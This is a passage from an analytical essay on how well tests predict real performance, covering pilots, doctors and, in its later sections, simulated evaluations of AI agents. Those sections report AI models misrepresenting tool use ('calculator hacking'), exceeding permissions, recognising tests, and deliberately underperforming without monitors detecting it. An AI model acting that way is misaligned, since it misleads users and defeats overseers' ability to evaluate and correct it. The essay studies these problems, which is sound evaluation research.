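In 1988, the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli distinguished between maximum performance, which is what people can do when they know they are being tested, and typical performance, which is what they usually do at work. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* lists three conditions for maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the evaluation is short enough for them to keep up the effort. Under these conditions almost everyone tries hard, so differences in performance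 come mainly from ability. In everyday work, they also come from how hard people try and how long they keep it up.

Simulator checks and line checks both meet all three conditions. At the three airlines that Todd and Thomas studied, nearly everyone met the standard on the line check, but the pilots had strong reason to do their best on those flights.

### How closely are the two related?

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed under test with their everyday speed at the till. Cascio and Aguinis (2001) report in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that the two were only slightly correlated. A later meta-analysis covering many kinds of work estimated the correlation at 0.42. At that correlation, about 64 percent of people in the top half under test would also be in the top half in everyday work.

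If pilots' maximum and typical performance correlate at only 0.42, a simulator check could not predict typical performance very well. Suppose a check correlates at 0.6 with maximum performance on real flights, and is related to typical performance only through maximum performance. Its correlation with typical performance would be 0.6 × 0.42, or about 0.25.

However, the true correlation between maximum and typical performance may be higher than 0.42. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes Sackett's view that little research has measured the relation directly. A fair comparison needs the same task, measured in the same way at the same time. Workplace studies rarely achieve this, and laboratory studies are too short to show how people perform over months. If a manager's maximum performance is measured at an assessment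 centre and typical performance in the office, the two may differ because the tasks differ.

Klehe and Anderson had 138 students do the same task for an hour and a half, looking up the prices of computer hardware on two retailers' websites. The computers also had games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter returned and visibly watched each student for five minutes, telling anyone who asked that it was just a check on how they were doing.

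| | Before | While watched | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The students worked about a third faster when the experimenter came in to watch and slowed down again afterwards, so neither practice nor tiredness can easily explain the change. Their search strategies were, if anything, slightly less efficient while they were being watched than in the final stretch.

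Being watched also changed who did best. Students' speeds in the two unwatched stretches correlated at 0.73, while their speed when watched correlated at 0.65 with the first stretch and 0.49 with the second. Five minutes is a short sample, so some of that is chance. Scores on a knowledge test taken beforehand correlated at 0.50 with speed when watched, but only 0.33 and 0.25 with speed before and after. Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern among MBA students, whose classmates rated how well they worked in teams. Ability predicted both maximum and typical performance, but motivation predicted only typical performance. Researchers may therefore overestimate how useful an ability test is if they validate it against work done under observation.

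Looking up prices is so dull that several students left early. A pilot with 200 passengers has much better reasons to pay attention, so the size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to the cockpit. Among professionals, the steps that seem unnecessary on the day are a better place to look for a gap between test and everyday performance.

### Watching without grading

In 1994, Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its new course on crew teamwork had changed how pilots behaved on ordinary flights. Many managers thought the airline's existing line checks and simulator training were good at uncovering problems with proficiency but did not show how crews really worked together (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003, *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*). Delta therefore asked researchers at the University of Texas to develop another way of observing crews, which became the Line Operations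 Safety Audit.

In an audit, an observer sits behind the crew on a scheduled flight and records problems, the crew's errors and how the crew handles them. The developers' biggest worry was that pilots would treat this as another line check and "fake good performance", so they removed the consequences for pilots. Observers write down no names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse to be observed, and the observer then takes another flight without asking why. Managers and the pilots' association sign an agreement not to use the results for discipline, and most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline. After more than 2,200 flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over an audit.

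Audits can reveal habits that line checks have failed to correct. Continental Airlines held an audit in 1996, trained all its pilots in managing errors, and held another audit in 2000. The second found 70 percent fewer approaches that broke the airline's rules for a stable approach, and better use of checklists. The figure comes from Continental's own training manager, and without a comparison airline, we can't tell whether the training caused the improvement. But Continental's captains already had to pass line checks before 1996, and those checks had left a great deal to improve.

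Audits also show things that other records miss. The FAA notes that flight recorders flag only the moments when an aeroplane exceeds a limit, and that voluntary reports cover only the events crews choose to report. An observer also sees the flights that go well. Staff at IranAir, which held its first audit in 2009, said in a paper described by the Flight Safety Foundation that recorder data can't show how the crew behaved or the circumstances they faced.

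Crews are still watched during an audit, even though they are not graded. The students sped up when an experimenter watched them without openly grading them. Crews probably fly a little more carefully than usual during an audit, so the gap between tested and everyday behaviour may be wider than it appears from audits.

Anonymity lets audits record how pilots normally fly, but it also limits the use of audits for validating a simulator check. An airline can learn that its pilots often skip a step they perform under test, but because it can't match an audited flight to a pilot's simulator grade, it can't learn whether the pilots who did best in the simulator are also the ones who follow the procedure in real flights.

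### Landings that crews should have abandoned

Unstable approaches are the clearest example of this gap in aviation. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aeroplane is well off its path, at the wrong speed, descending too quickly or not yet set up for landing. Most airlines then require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) state that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and that crews continued to land in 95 to 97 percent of those cases. At these rates, 1,000 approaches would include 35 to 40 unstable ones, of which one or two would end in a go-around.

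Those figures come partly from a 2011 review, so current rates may differ. They also depend on what counts as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around if the aeroplane exceeds a single limit, but their flight-data programmes often report only approaches that exceed more than one. The approaches left out are the mildest, and crews are probably even less likely to abandon those. Compliance with the rule as written may therefore be below 3 percent.

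Lack of skill doesn't seem to be why pilots land from unstable approaches instead of going around. In a survey for the project, pilots rated their confidence in performing a go-around at about 5.3 out of 6, whether they were recalling an approach they had abandoned or one they had continued. Blajev and Curtis don't report how often pilots go around in simulator checks, but a pilot who landed from an unstable approach in front of an examiner would risk a poor grade. If nearly every pilot goes around under test and nearly every pilot lands from an unstable approach on regular flights, premise 5 is false for this decision, whether or not premise 3 is true.

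Blajev and Curtis argue that going around could have prevented 54 percent of all accidents, but one of their two arguments for this figure is mistaken. They start from a study in which going around could have prevented 83 percent of runway excursions, where an aeroplane leaves the runway. They multiply this by the 65 percent of accidents that happen during approach and landing, but by their own figures, excursions make up only 33 percent of accidents. The study therefore supports 0.83 × 0.33, or about 27 percent. The 54 percent figure depends on another analysis they cite, which found that going around could have prevented more than 80 percent of all approach and landing accidents. Either figure would justify taking the rule seriously, although it is easier to see after an accident that a crew should have gone around.

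### Doctors who don't know they are being tested

Medical researchers can study consultations without a visible observer by sending an actor who books an appointment, describes a rehearsed complaint and later records what the doctor asked and examined. In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans and colleagues sent such actors to Dutch family doctors and also tested the same doctors with actors presenting the same complaints. In their own practices, the doctors did less of what agreed standards required than they did under test. Their total scores in the two settings were barely correlated, though the correlation was stronger once the researchers accounted for the doctors' efficiency and the length of the consultation.

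Rethans and colleagues concluded that a doctor who performs below standard in practice does not necessarily lack competence. For certification, it matters more that a doctor who has shown competence under test may still leave out important steps at work. Doctors sometimes recognise the actors posing as patients. Actors also can't simulate injuries such as a ruptured spleen, so the method suits routine consultations better than emergencies.

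### Why people depart from what they did under test

The go-around survey gives some evidence about causes. Blajev and Curtis report answers from 2,340 pilots, who recalled a recent unstable approach and rated what had influenced their decision. Pilots who had both gone around and landed in recent years were assigned one of the two to recall at random, which makes the groups easier to compare. (The groups were very unequal, at 16 and 36 percent of the sample. Either the researchers intended this or many pilots in one group dropped out.) On a scale from 1 to 4, these pilots gave the following average ratings:

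| Influence on the decision | Recalled going around | Recalled landing |
|---|---|---|
| How unstable the aeroplane was | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Pressure from peers | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Reluctance to take on the demands of a go-around | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Commercial pressure, such as schedules | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Fatigue | 1.64 | 1.77 |
| Company pressure to land | 1.27 | 1.25 |

The differences for fatigue and company pressure were not statistically significant. The pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier, on average, and those who had landed may have played down the danger to justify themselves. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what pilots believe than of what influenced them at the time.

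Going around takes effort because the crew has to climb away, talk to air traffic control and fly the approach again. Reluctance to do this had a small but reliable association with landing instead, whereas under test the extra work earns a good grade.

Time pressure also differs between a test and work. On a real flight, unlike a simulated one, a late arrival can make passengers miss their connections. A family doctor with a full waiting room has a similar reason to shorten an examination, which is consistent with the importance of consultation time in the Dutch study.

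The survey provides little evidence that fatigue was to blame, but people may not remember how tired they were three years ago. Pilots who recalled landing did report managing their fatigue less well. A pilot can sleep properly the night before a check, but this is harder before every early departure.

Local custom seems to matter more. If colleagues routinely land from slightly unstable approaches and nothing happens, a new pilot learns that the written rule need not be followed. Among pilots who had gone around, 56 percent remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 percent of those who had landed. Managers may not notice the custom. The 34 managers who gave an estimate thought, on average, that crews across the industry followed the rule 20 percent of the time, nearly seven times the figure that Blajev and Curtis report.

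Company reprimands were a weak incentive, though they did not favour landing. Of the pilots randomly assigned to recall landing from an unstable approach, 45 percent said their company reprimanded pilots for continuing such an approach, and only 4 percent said it reprimanded them for going around. A pilot who expected no reprimand for either choice would have little incentive to accept the inconvenience of a second approach.

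These pilots were still observed to some extent. Another pilot sat beside them, and 91 percent of the managers in a companion survey said their company analysed flight data. But often nobody acted on what the data showed. More than a third of the managers did not agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the rule, although some may have left this to a colleague.

A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis off the record that their crews followed the rule nearly 100 percent of the time. If that is accurate, the gap is avoidable. It would also suggest that an airline can do more to close the gap through management than through a harder simulator check, because its pilots already know how to go around.

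### When departing from the procedure is good judgment

A pilot might reply that landing is often the right decision. Going around is also risky, and crews reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aeroplane's limits. An aeroplane that is slightly fast at 900 feet, above a long dry runway, may be safe by 500 feet. The emergency doctors who transferred simulated patients more readily than real ones could reasonably defend their decisions in a similar way, because severe injuries were much rarer at work than in the simulations.

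The rules partly support this reply. The Flight Safety Foundation's older guidance required an ordinary approach in clear weather to be stable by 500 feet, but allowed a pilot circling to another runway to level the wings as late as 300 feet. Pilots in the survey thought they should be on the correct path by about 800 feet but could still correct their speed and rate of descent at about 500. Blajev and Curtis proposed guidelines that leave more room for judgment. Curtis explained in Premium on Safety (2020) that a crew slightly outside the limits could continue if it reasonably expected to be within them at the next checkpoint. This would allow some landings that the old guidance counted as violations.

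But the reply can't excuse every departure, and there are ways to find out how many it does excuse. If pilots are using good judgment, they should go around more often when landing is more dangerous. To some extent they do. In the randomly assigned groups, the runway was wet, icy or otherwise contaminated in 12 percent of the go-arounds and 6 percent of the landings. If crews go around from 3 percent of unstable approaches overall, a contaminated runway roughly doubles the odds:

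(3 / 97) × (12 / 6) ≈ 0.062

The estimated probability of going around is about 6 percent, which suggests that about 94 percent of crews would still land on a contaminated runway. The estimate is rough because it relies on pilots' memories. Crews seem to recognise the added danger but to set their threshold for going around so high that the danger seldom changes what they do.

The pilots' later opinions also count against the reply. Those who had landed tended to agree that they should not have made that decision, averaging 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 among those who had gone around. Most described the landing as normal, so a bad outcome doesn't explain the regret. Some may simply have regretted breaking a rule.

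A reason that a crew gives in advance is more convincing than one it gives afterwards. Blajev and Curtis suggest that, on a long dry runway, a crew could agree before descending to allow ten seconds for touching down instead of the usual seven. An airline could then tell a considered exception from an excuse. Researchers who send actors to doctors as patients could similarly ask a doctor why he or she left out an examination, and only then reveal who the patient was. Other doctors could judge the reasons without knowing whether the consultation was a test. A doctor could not claim to know the patient already, since the actor is a stranger, but having planned to check the next week if the problem hadn't cleared up might be a good reason.

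The most direct evidence would come from comparing the same decision with and without an examiner aboard, since the examiner's presence should not change what good judgment requires for a given runway, weather and state of the aeroplane. Flight recorders run on line checks as well as ordinary flights, so an airline could compare how often crews go around from similar unstable approaches in each. If approaches were unstable as often on line checks as on ordinary flights, 1,000 checks would include 35 to 40 unstable approaches, and at the ordinary rate crews would abandon only one or two. If they abandoned 15, it would be hard to argue that crews who land from unstable approaches on ordinary flights do so as a matter of judgment. Crews probably fly fewer unstable approaches when an examiner is aboard, so the airline might need to combine several years of checks.

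## Simulated tests of AI agents and their behaviour in use

Most tests of AI agents use a simulated environment and an automatic marker, and often a simulated user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how these work together in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The environment is the database of an imaginary shop or airline. A second AI model plays a customer who wants, say, to return part of an order. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes records, and must follow the company's policies. A program then compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the required information.

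Companies often rely on people to evaluate agents instead. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were in use or on trial in 2025 and found that 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation. It also found that 75 percent of teams used no formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable ones existed. Human evaluation is slow, which is a reason to ask how far the five premises hold for simulated tests.

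### What the marker records

A program that compares databases always gives the same grade for the same result, so it avoids the disagreements between examiners that trouble airlines. But it can be consistently wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of a set of airline tasks, presumably because the right response in those tasks was to refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that scored 50 percent would be only 12 points better than one that did nothing.

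Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks and then say whether the agent had succeeded. The participants judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures and 67 percent of those it marked as passes. The benchmark's mark therefore barely predicted whether the customer thought the agent had succeeded.

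The marker may still have been right most of the time, because customers can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids. The marker and the customers were measuring different things, and a company has to decide which it cares about before it sets a pass mark.

Physical tasks often have no database to check, so another AI model may judge whether a robot succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a judge catches and the share of successes it recognises. The Delta examiners who watched a video of a simulator flight scored about 0.76 on this measure. The comparison is loose because the tasks were very different, but it suggests that automatic judges have roughly as much difficulty telling success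 from failure as human ones.

Airlines train their examiners and measure how well they agree, but in Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between markers. He chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### Thousands of runs

Premise 2 should be much easier to establish for agents than for people. A pilot who has flown an emergency once knows what is coming the second time, but a developer can start an agent afresh with no memory of earlier attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task 70 percent of the time, 1,000 runs will usually measure that rate to within about three percentage points. The developer can also change one detail of the task, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. (Very rare failures are still hard to rule out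 this way.)

Rerunning a task removes the luck of the individual run but doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks. The anaesthetists' marks varied most from one task to another. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. Average scores ranged from 62 out of 100 for technology research to 30 for human resources. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks or stricter marking, but a company choosing an agent for human resources would learn little from its score in technology research.

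Test results also depend on the whole agent, which consists of a model and the software that supplies its instructions and tools. In *AlphaEval*, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in one commercial product, the best result of all, and 53.45 in another. Newer models have since replaced it, but the 11-point gap is still a reason not to judge an agent by its model alone. A company that changes either the model or the software has a new agent to test. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep old models running because newer ones break their agents.

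The simulated user adds a source of error that more runs cannot remove, because a customer who is easy to serve makes the agent look better in every run. Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. With three runs for each customer, luck may explain some of this difference but probably not all of it.

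### Simulated customers and real people

Premise 3 requires evidence from outside the simulation. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the automatic marker judged that the agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest.

Simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only say that they needed help with a return. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers. The agent did worse with four models trained specially to imitate people than it did with people,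 but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the instructions for the role.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates how well agents do on hard tasks and overestimates how well they do on moderate ones. They ran an agent five times on each retail task with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0 to 100 percent. People in the United States then tried the same tasks with the agent. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60 percent.

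The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. An agent that never succeeded in simulation can't do worse with people, so any difference has to be an improvement. Five runs are also too few to identify the hardest tasks reliably. If an agent's true success rate on a task with simulated customers is 20 percent, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the tasks labelled hardest were probably not that hard. The drop from 60 to 39 percent is harder to dismiss, although it is based on only three tasks.

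These errors nearly cancel out in the average. The simulated success rate across all 18 tasks was 50 percent, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and the rate with people was 45.2 percent. A developer who compared only the averages would think the simulator was quite accurate.

The agent's success rate also varied between groups of customers, which the average doesn't show. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the second group had only 22 people. A single simulated customer could not have predicted both results. Similarly, if an examiner gives every pilot the same easy colleague, the test may not predict how well they work with more difficult ones.

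The people in these studies were also role-playing. They followed written instructions and had no money at stake, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger or smaller than the studies found.

### Lights that were still on

A simulator can also misrepresent the physical world. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the same commands to smart lights in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera recorded the lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. The camera showed 42 failures, in which a light that should have gone off was still on a fraction of a second later. Once the lights had settled, they were in the right state in all 240 trials.

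Whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on how soon the result matters. A half-second delay in turning off a bedroom lamp rarely matters, but an agent that switches off a machine and immediately tells someone it is safe to touch would need to be tested in a simulator that gets the delay right.

These 240 trials used scripted commands, which let the researchers test the simulator separately from any agent's choices. When a live AI agent chose the actions, the camera recorded the same kind of failure in 12 of 32 trials, and again none remained once the lights had settled.

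An obvious remedy is to run the test in a second simulator. Zhan and colleagues did this for 160 of the trials, and the two simulators agreed whenever both produced a result. Requiring a pass in both lowered the share of cleared trials that failed in reality from 18.75 to 17.5 percent, but only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse to produce a result for the 40 trials with the shortest delay. Both simulators left out the same thing, so their agreement was no evidence that either was right.

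Measuring real lights was more useful. Zhan and colleagues recorded how often different kinds of check failed in some setups and used the rates to forecast failures in a setup they had not measured. The forecasts did better than cruder failure rates in all 11 later sessions, but a simple table of each device's usual delays did better than the forecasts in seven of the last eight.

The researchers chose very short delays to find where the simulator broke down, so 42 in 240 shouldn't be taken as a typical failure rate. They also ran 200 trials at two other sites and found no false passes in what the devices reported or in their settled state, but the cameras there couldn't time events shorter than a second.

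### Five AI interviewers

The most encouraging results come from agents that interview people for research. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and AI use in office work. They ran all 15 combinations with simulated participants and then with 450 people, 30 for each combination. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.86. Ten of the correlations were between 0.74 and 1, and the lowest two were 0.67 for participants' overall experience and 0.60 for how comfortable they felt.

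Ivey and colleagues designed their simulated participants more carefully than most. Each had a set of memories, some sensitive, and differed from the others in traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose. Experts who read excerpts rated the simulated participants just as realistic as the human ones.

But several features of the study would tend to raise the correlations. The researchers adjusted the mix of traits to match what the human participants reported about themselves, which a developer without a human study couldn't do. Each result was also an average over 30 interviews, which removed much of the random variation. The same AI model marked the simulated and human transcripts on most measures, so any quirk in its marking would have affected both. Overall experience and comfort were the only measures on which people, not the model, scored the human interviews, and these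 had the two lowest correlations. With 15 studies, the 95 percent interval for the comfort correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.85, and even this interval assumes that studies that shared an interviewer are independent.

Simulated participants also tended to say when they didn't want to discuss something, which prompted the interviewer to move on, whereas real people often said nothing and complained in the survey afterwards. An interviewer could look considerate in simulation because the participants told it when to stop.

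These results are compatible with the customer service studies. The correlations measure how agents compare with one another, while Zhou and colleagues compared one agent's success rate in the two settings. Simulated customers could raise or lower every agent's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking. Simulated tests are more reliable when a company is choosing between two agents, which mainly requires the ranking, than when it is deciding whether any agent is good enough to deal with customers, which requires an accurate success rate.

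### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has run the closest AI equivalent to a study that follows candidates from a simulator test into their jobs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a newer model write one instead. An automatic grader measured how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the newer model's release, the same grader measured how often each kind occurred in its real conversations. Over 60 forecasts covering three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

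That correlation is very high, but much of it may have the same cause as in the earlier example of students and surgeons. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would probably correlate well too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better overall. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy mattered most.

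Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's term for when a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setup and the real one, including differences in the tools. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

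This is better evidence on premise 3 than airlines have published about their own checks. But it covers only single replies in ordinary chats, and an agent's worst mistake may come after hundreds of steps.

OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test using 120,000 sessions in which the company's staff had worked with an agent. Another AI model imitated the tools so that nothing touched live systems. At first a detector could easily tell the imitation from real tool use, but it did hardly better than chance after the researchers gave the imitating model the relevant code and examples of real tool outputs.

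### Judgment in a test that tells the agent everything

An agent shows judgment when it works out what a user wants, whether it is allowed to do that, and when to stop and ask. If a simulated customer gives every detail in the first message, the agent needs little of this judgment. It is then like a pilot who knows which engine will fail, and its score mostly reflects how well it carries out a task already defined for it.

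Tests of medical AI have the same weakness. According to *VeriSim* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI with less cooperative simulated patients, simulated patients tend to give accurate, coherent and complete histories as soon as they are asked. Real patients forget symptoms or leave out embarrassing ones. A medical chatbot could therefore diagnose every simulated patient correctly and still fail with real ones because it doesn't ask again about symptoms they left out.

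The tasks in *AlphaEval* demand more judgment because Lu and colleagues kept the companies' vague requests and unstated requirements. This makes the test more like real work, but it doesn't show that scores predict how agents perform in those companies. Showing that would require a separate study that tracked the agents in use.

Some tests target judgment directly. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its released version, did so in 48 percent of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

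This is a large and important improvement, but an agent that gave up at the first difficulty would also score zero. The test is more informative alongside cases where the agent should carry on, as with surgeons deciding when to stop an operation. A developer that has studied an incident can also train its next model to avoid that particular mistake, but the model may not have learned the general lesson.

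A broader comparison showed a smaller improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results measure different things, so both can be accurate. But a customer who saw only the fall from 48 percent to zero would probably expect too much of the model elsewhere. The system card warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

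### When the model recognises the test

Premise 5 is the hardest to establish for AI agents because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Pilots in a simulator obviously know they are being tested, and researchers have some idea of the effect, since people's maximum performance under test tends to exceed their typical performance at work. Developers have to find out whether a model has recognised the test, and then what difference that makes.

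In 2025, Anthropic withheld some test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in similar real situations (company report, quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests put the model in extreme situations designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised many of the other tests without saying so.

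Later models have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

OpenAI measured recognition by asking GPT-5.2 to say whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It labelled almost all of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. If "almost all" means 95 percent, the formula used earlier for the emergency doctors gives

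sensitivity = ln(0.95 / 0.05) − ln(0.054 / 0.946) = 2.94 + 2.86 ≈ 5.8

The model was far better at recognising a test than the doctors were at identifying a patient who needed a trauma centre. The doctors had a sensitivity of about 2 when telling severe injuries from minor ones.

The model chose "test" 5.1 percent of the time for conversations that OpenAI had simulated from real ones. This was almost the same as its rate for real conversations, so its sensitivity to the difference was about zero. Using real users' words seems to remove most of the clues.

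A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unless prompted, and a model that does think about it may behave no differently. OpenAI searches models' written reasoning for what it calls metagaming, or thinking about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. It then looks separately for cases where the model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines the test.

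This depends on the model writing its thoughts down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told it to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. A model that never mentions the test may therefore be unaware of it, or may have noticed it without writing that down.

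A more direct method is to compare behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test, as an airline could compare go-arounds with and without an examiner aboard. Replaying real conversations provides part of this comparison, and developers can run the same marker on real use after release. OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use for misbehaviour once customers have access to the model.

The method is weakest for the situations that matter most. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Hardly any real conversation gives a model the chance to blackmail someone, so developers who want to test for that have to invent scenarios, which are the kind that models recognise as tests.

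Agents can also mistake real use for a test, as GPT-5.2 did in about one in 20 real conversations. This could matter because an agent that believes records are fake might be less careful about deleting them.

### How agents differ from human candidates

Researchers can study how agents that fail a simulated test perform in real use, which Kane pointed out they can't do with people who fail a licensing test. Ivey and colleagues tested all five interviewers with people, regardless of how badly the interviewers had done in simulation. Surprisingly few developers have done the same, although they could avoid range restriction altogether for tasks where a mistake does little harm or a person can approve each action.

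Agents can also learn the test itself. Seshadri and colleagues used an older model as their agent because newer ones might have been trained on τ-bench's tasks. A pilot who knows the scenario in advance still has to fly it, but a model may have memorised the answer. Training on test-like tasks can make an agent better, much as practising for the FLS test can make a resident better, but the score is then a weaker guide to how the agent will handle anything new. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some test material out of training. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could resist attempts to trick it into giving dangerous help, half of the attacks in each fixed test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training.

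A false pass has different consequences when the candidate can be copied. Suppose that a test wrongly passes 1 percent of candidates, and that an airline hires 1,000 pilots who passed it. About 10 of them will be unsafe, probably in different ways. Now suppose that a company tests one agent with the same chance of error and runs 1,000 copies. There is a 99 percent chance that none is unsafe and a 1 percent chance that all of them are. The expected number is still 10, but the worst case is much worse, because every copy may make the same mistake on the same day. (The company does get something in return, since one correction can repair every copy, while an airline has to retrain its pilots one at a time.)

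The last difference, and the hardest to measure, is that nobody can assume an agent has the background a person brings to a test. An examiner who watches a pilot deal with an engine fire takes a great deal for granted, including that the pilot wants to land alive and understands what a passenger is. The test can be short because years of ordinary life and training have already covered the rest. When an agent takes a test designed for people, the test may miss mistakes that people don't make. The airline tasks, for example, had no safeguard against an agent passing by staying silent, perhaps because no customer-service trainee would try that.

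In a similar case, called calculator hacking, an assistant did sums in a web browser and presented this as research. Few examiners would think to check for that. OpenAI identified the behaviour in GPT-5.1 and later found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have revealed it before the model's release. Such a search doesn't require anyone to guess the mistake in advance, so it is a useful addition to tests that do.

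## How much authority a pass can justify

Even if all five premises hold, someone has to set a pass mark and decide what people who pass may do. This step is the last of Kane's four inferences, and it depends on how often the test gives the wrong result and how serious each kind of error is.

### False passes and false fails

As well as false passes, who would be unsafe at work, a test produces false fails, who would have been safe. Suppose that 1,000 candidates take a test and that 100 of them would be unsafe:

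| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Fail | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 candidates who pass, 40 (4.5 percent) are unsafe, which is less than half the rate among all candidates. Of the 105 who fail, 45 (43 percent) would have been safe.

These percentages depend on how many of the candidates are unsafe. If only 20 of the 1,000 were unsafe, the same test would fail 12 of them and 49 of the safe ones. Fewer than 1 percent of those who passed would be unsafe, but 80 percent of those who failed would be safe. An airline that tests experienced captains is probably closer to this case, so it has good reason to give a captain who fails a second test before ending their career.

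However, retests let more unsafe people through. In the first example, suppose everyone who failed took a second, equally accurate test, and luck on one test was unrelated to luck on the other. Another 24 unsafe candidates and about 43 safe ones would pass, and the share of unsafe people among those who passed would rise from 4.5 to 6.7 percent. Training between the attempts may make some of the 24 safe, but the second pass alone doesn't show that it has.

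The right pass mark depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a higher mark would fail 80 of the 100 unsafe candidates and 165 of the 900 safe ones. It would prevent 20 false passes and add 120 false fails, so it is worth adopting only if a false pass is more than six times as bad as a false fail. This is easy to accept for an airline captain, since a false fail usually leads to some extra training and a false pass may lead to deaths. It is harder to accept for the only surgeon willing to work at a remote hospital, because failing a safe surgeon could leave patients with nobody to operate on them.

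AI agents can also fail unfairly. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot runs in which, about a quarter of the time, the instructions omitted or contradicted a condition for success. Raising the pass mark on such a test would mostly require agents to get better at guessing how they will be marked.

The harm from a false pass also depends on what the pass allows. An unsafe captain is less dangerous with an examiner in the next seat than with a new first officer. An airline could therefore reasonably set a lower pass mark for starting supervised flying than for full command.

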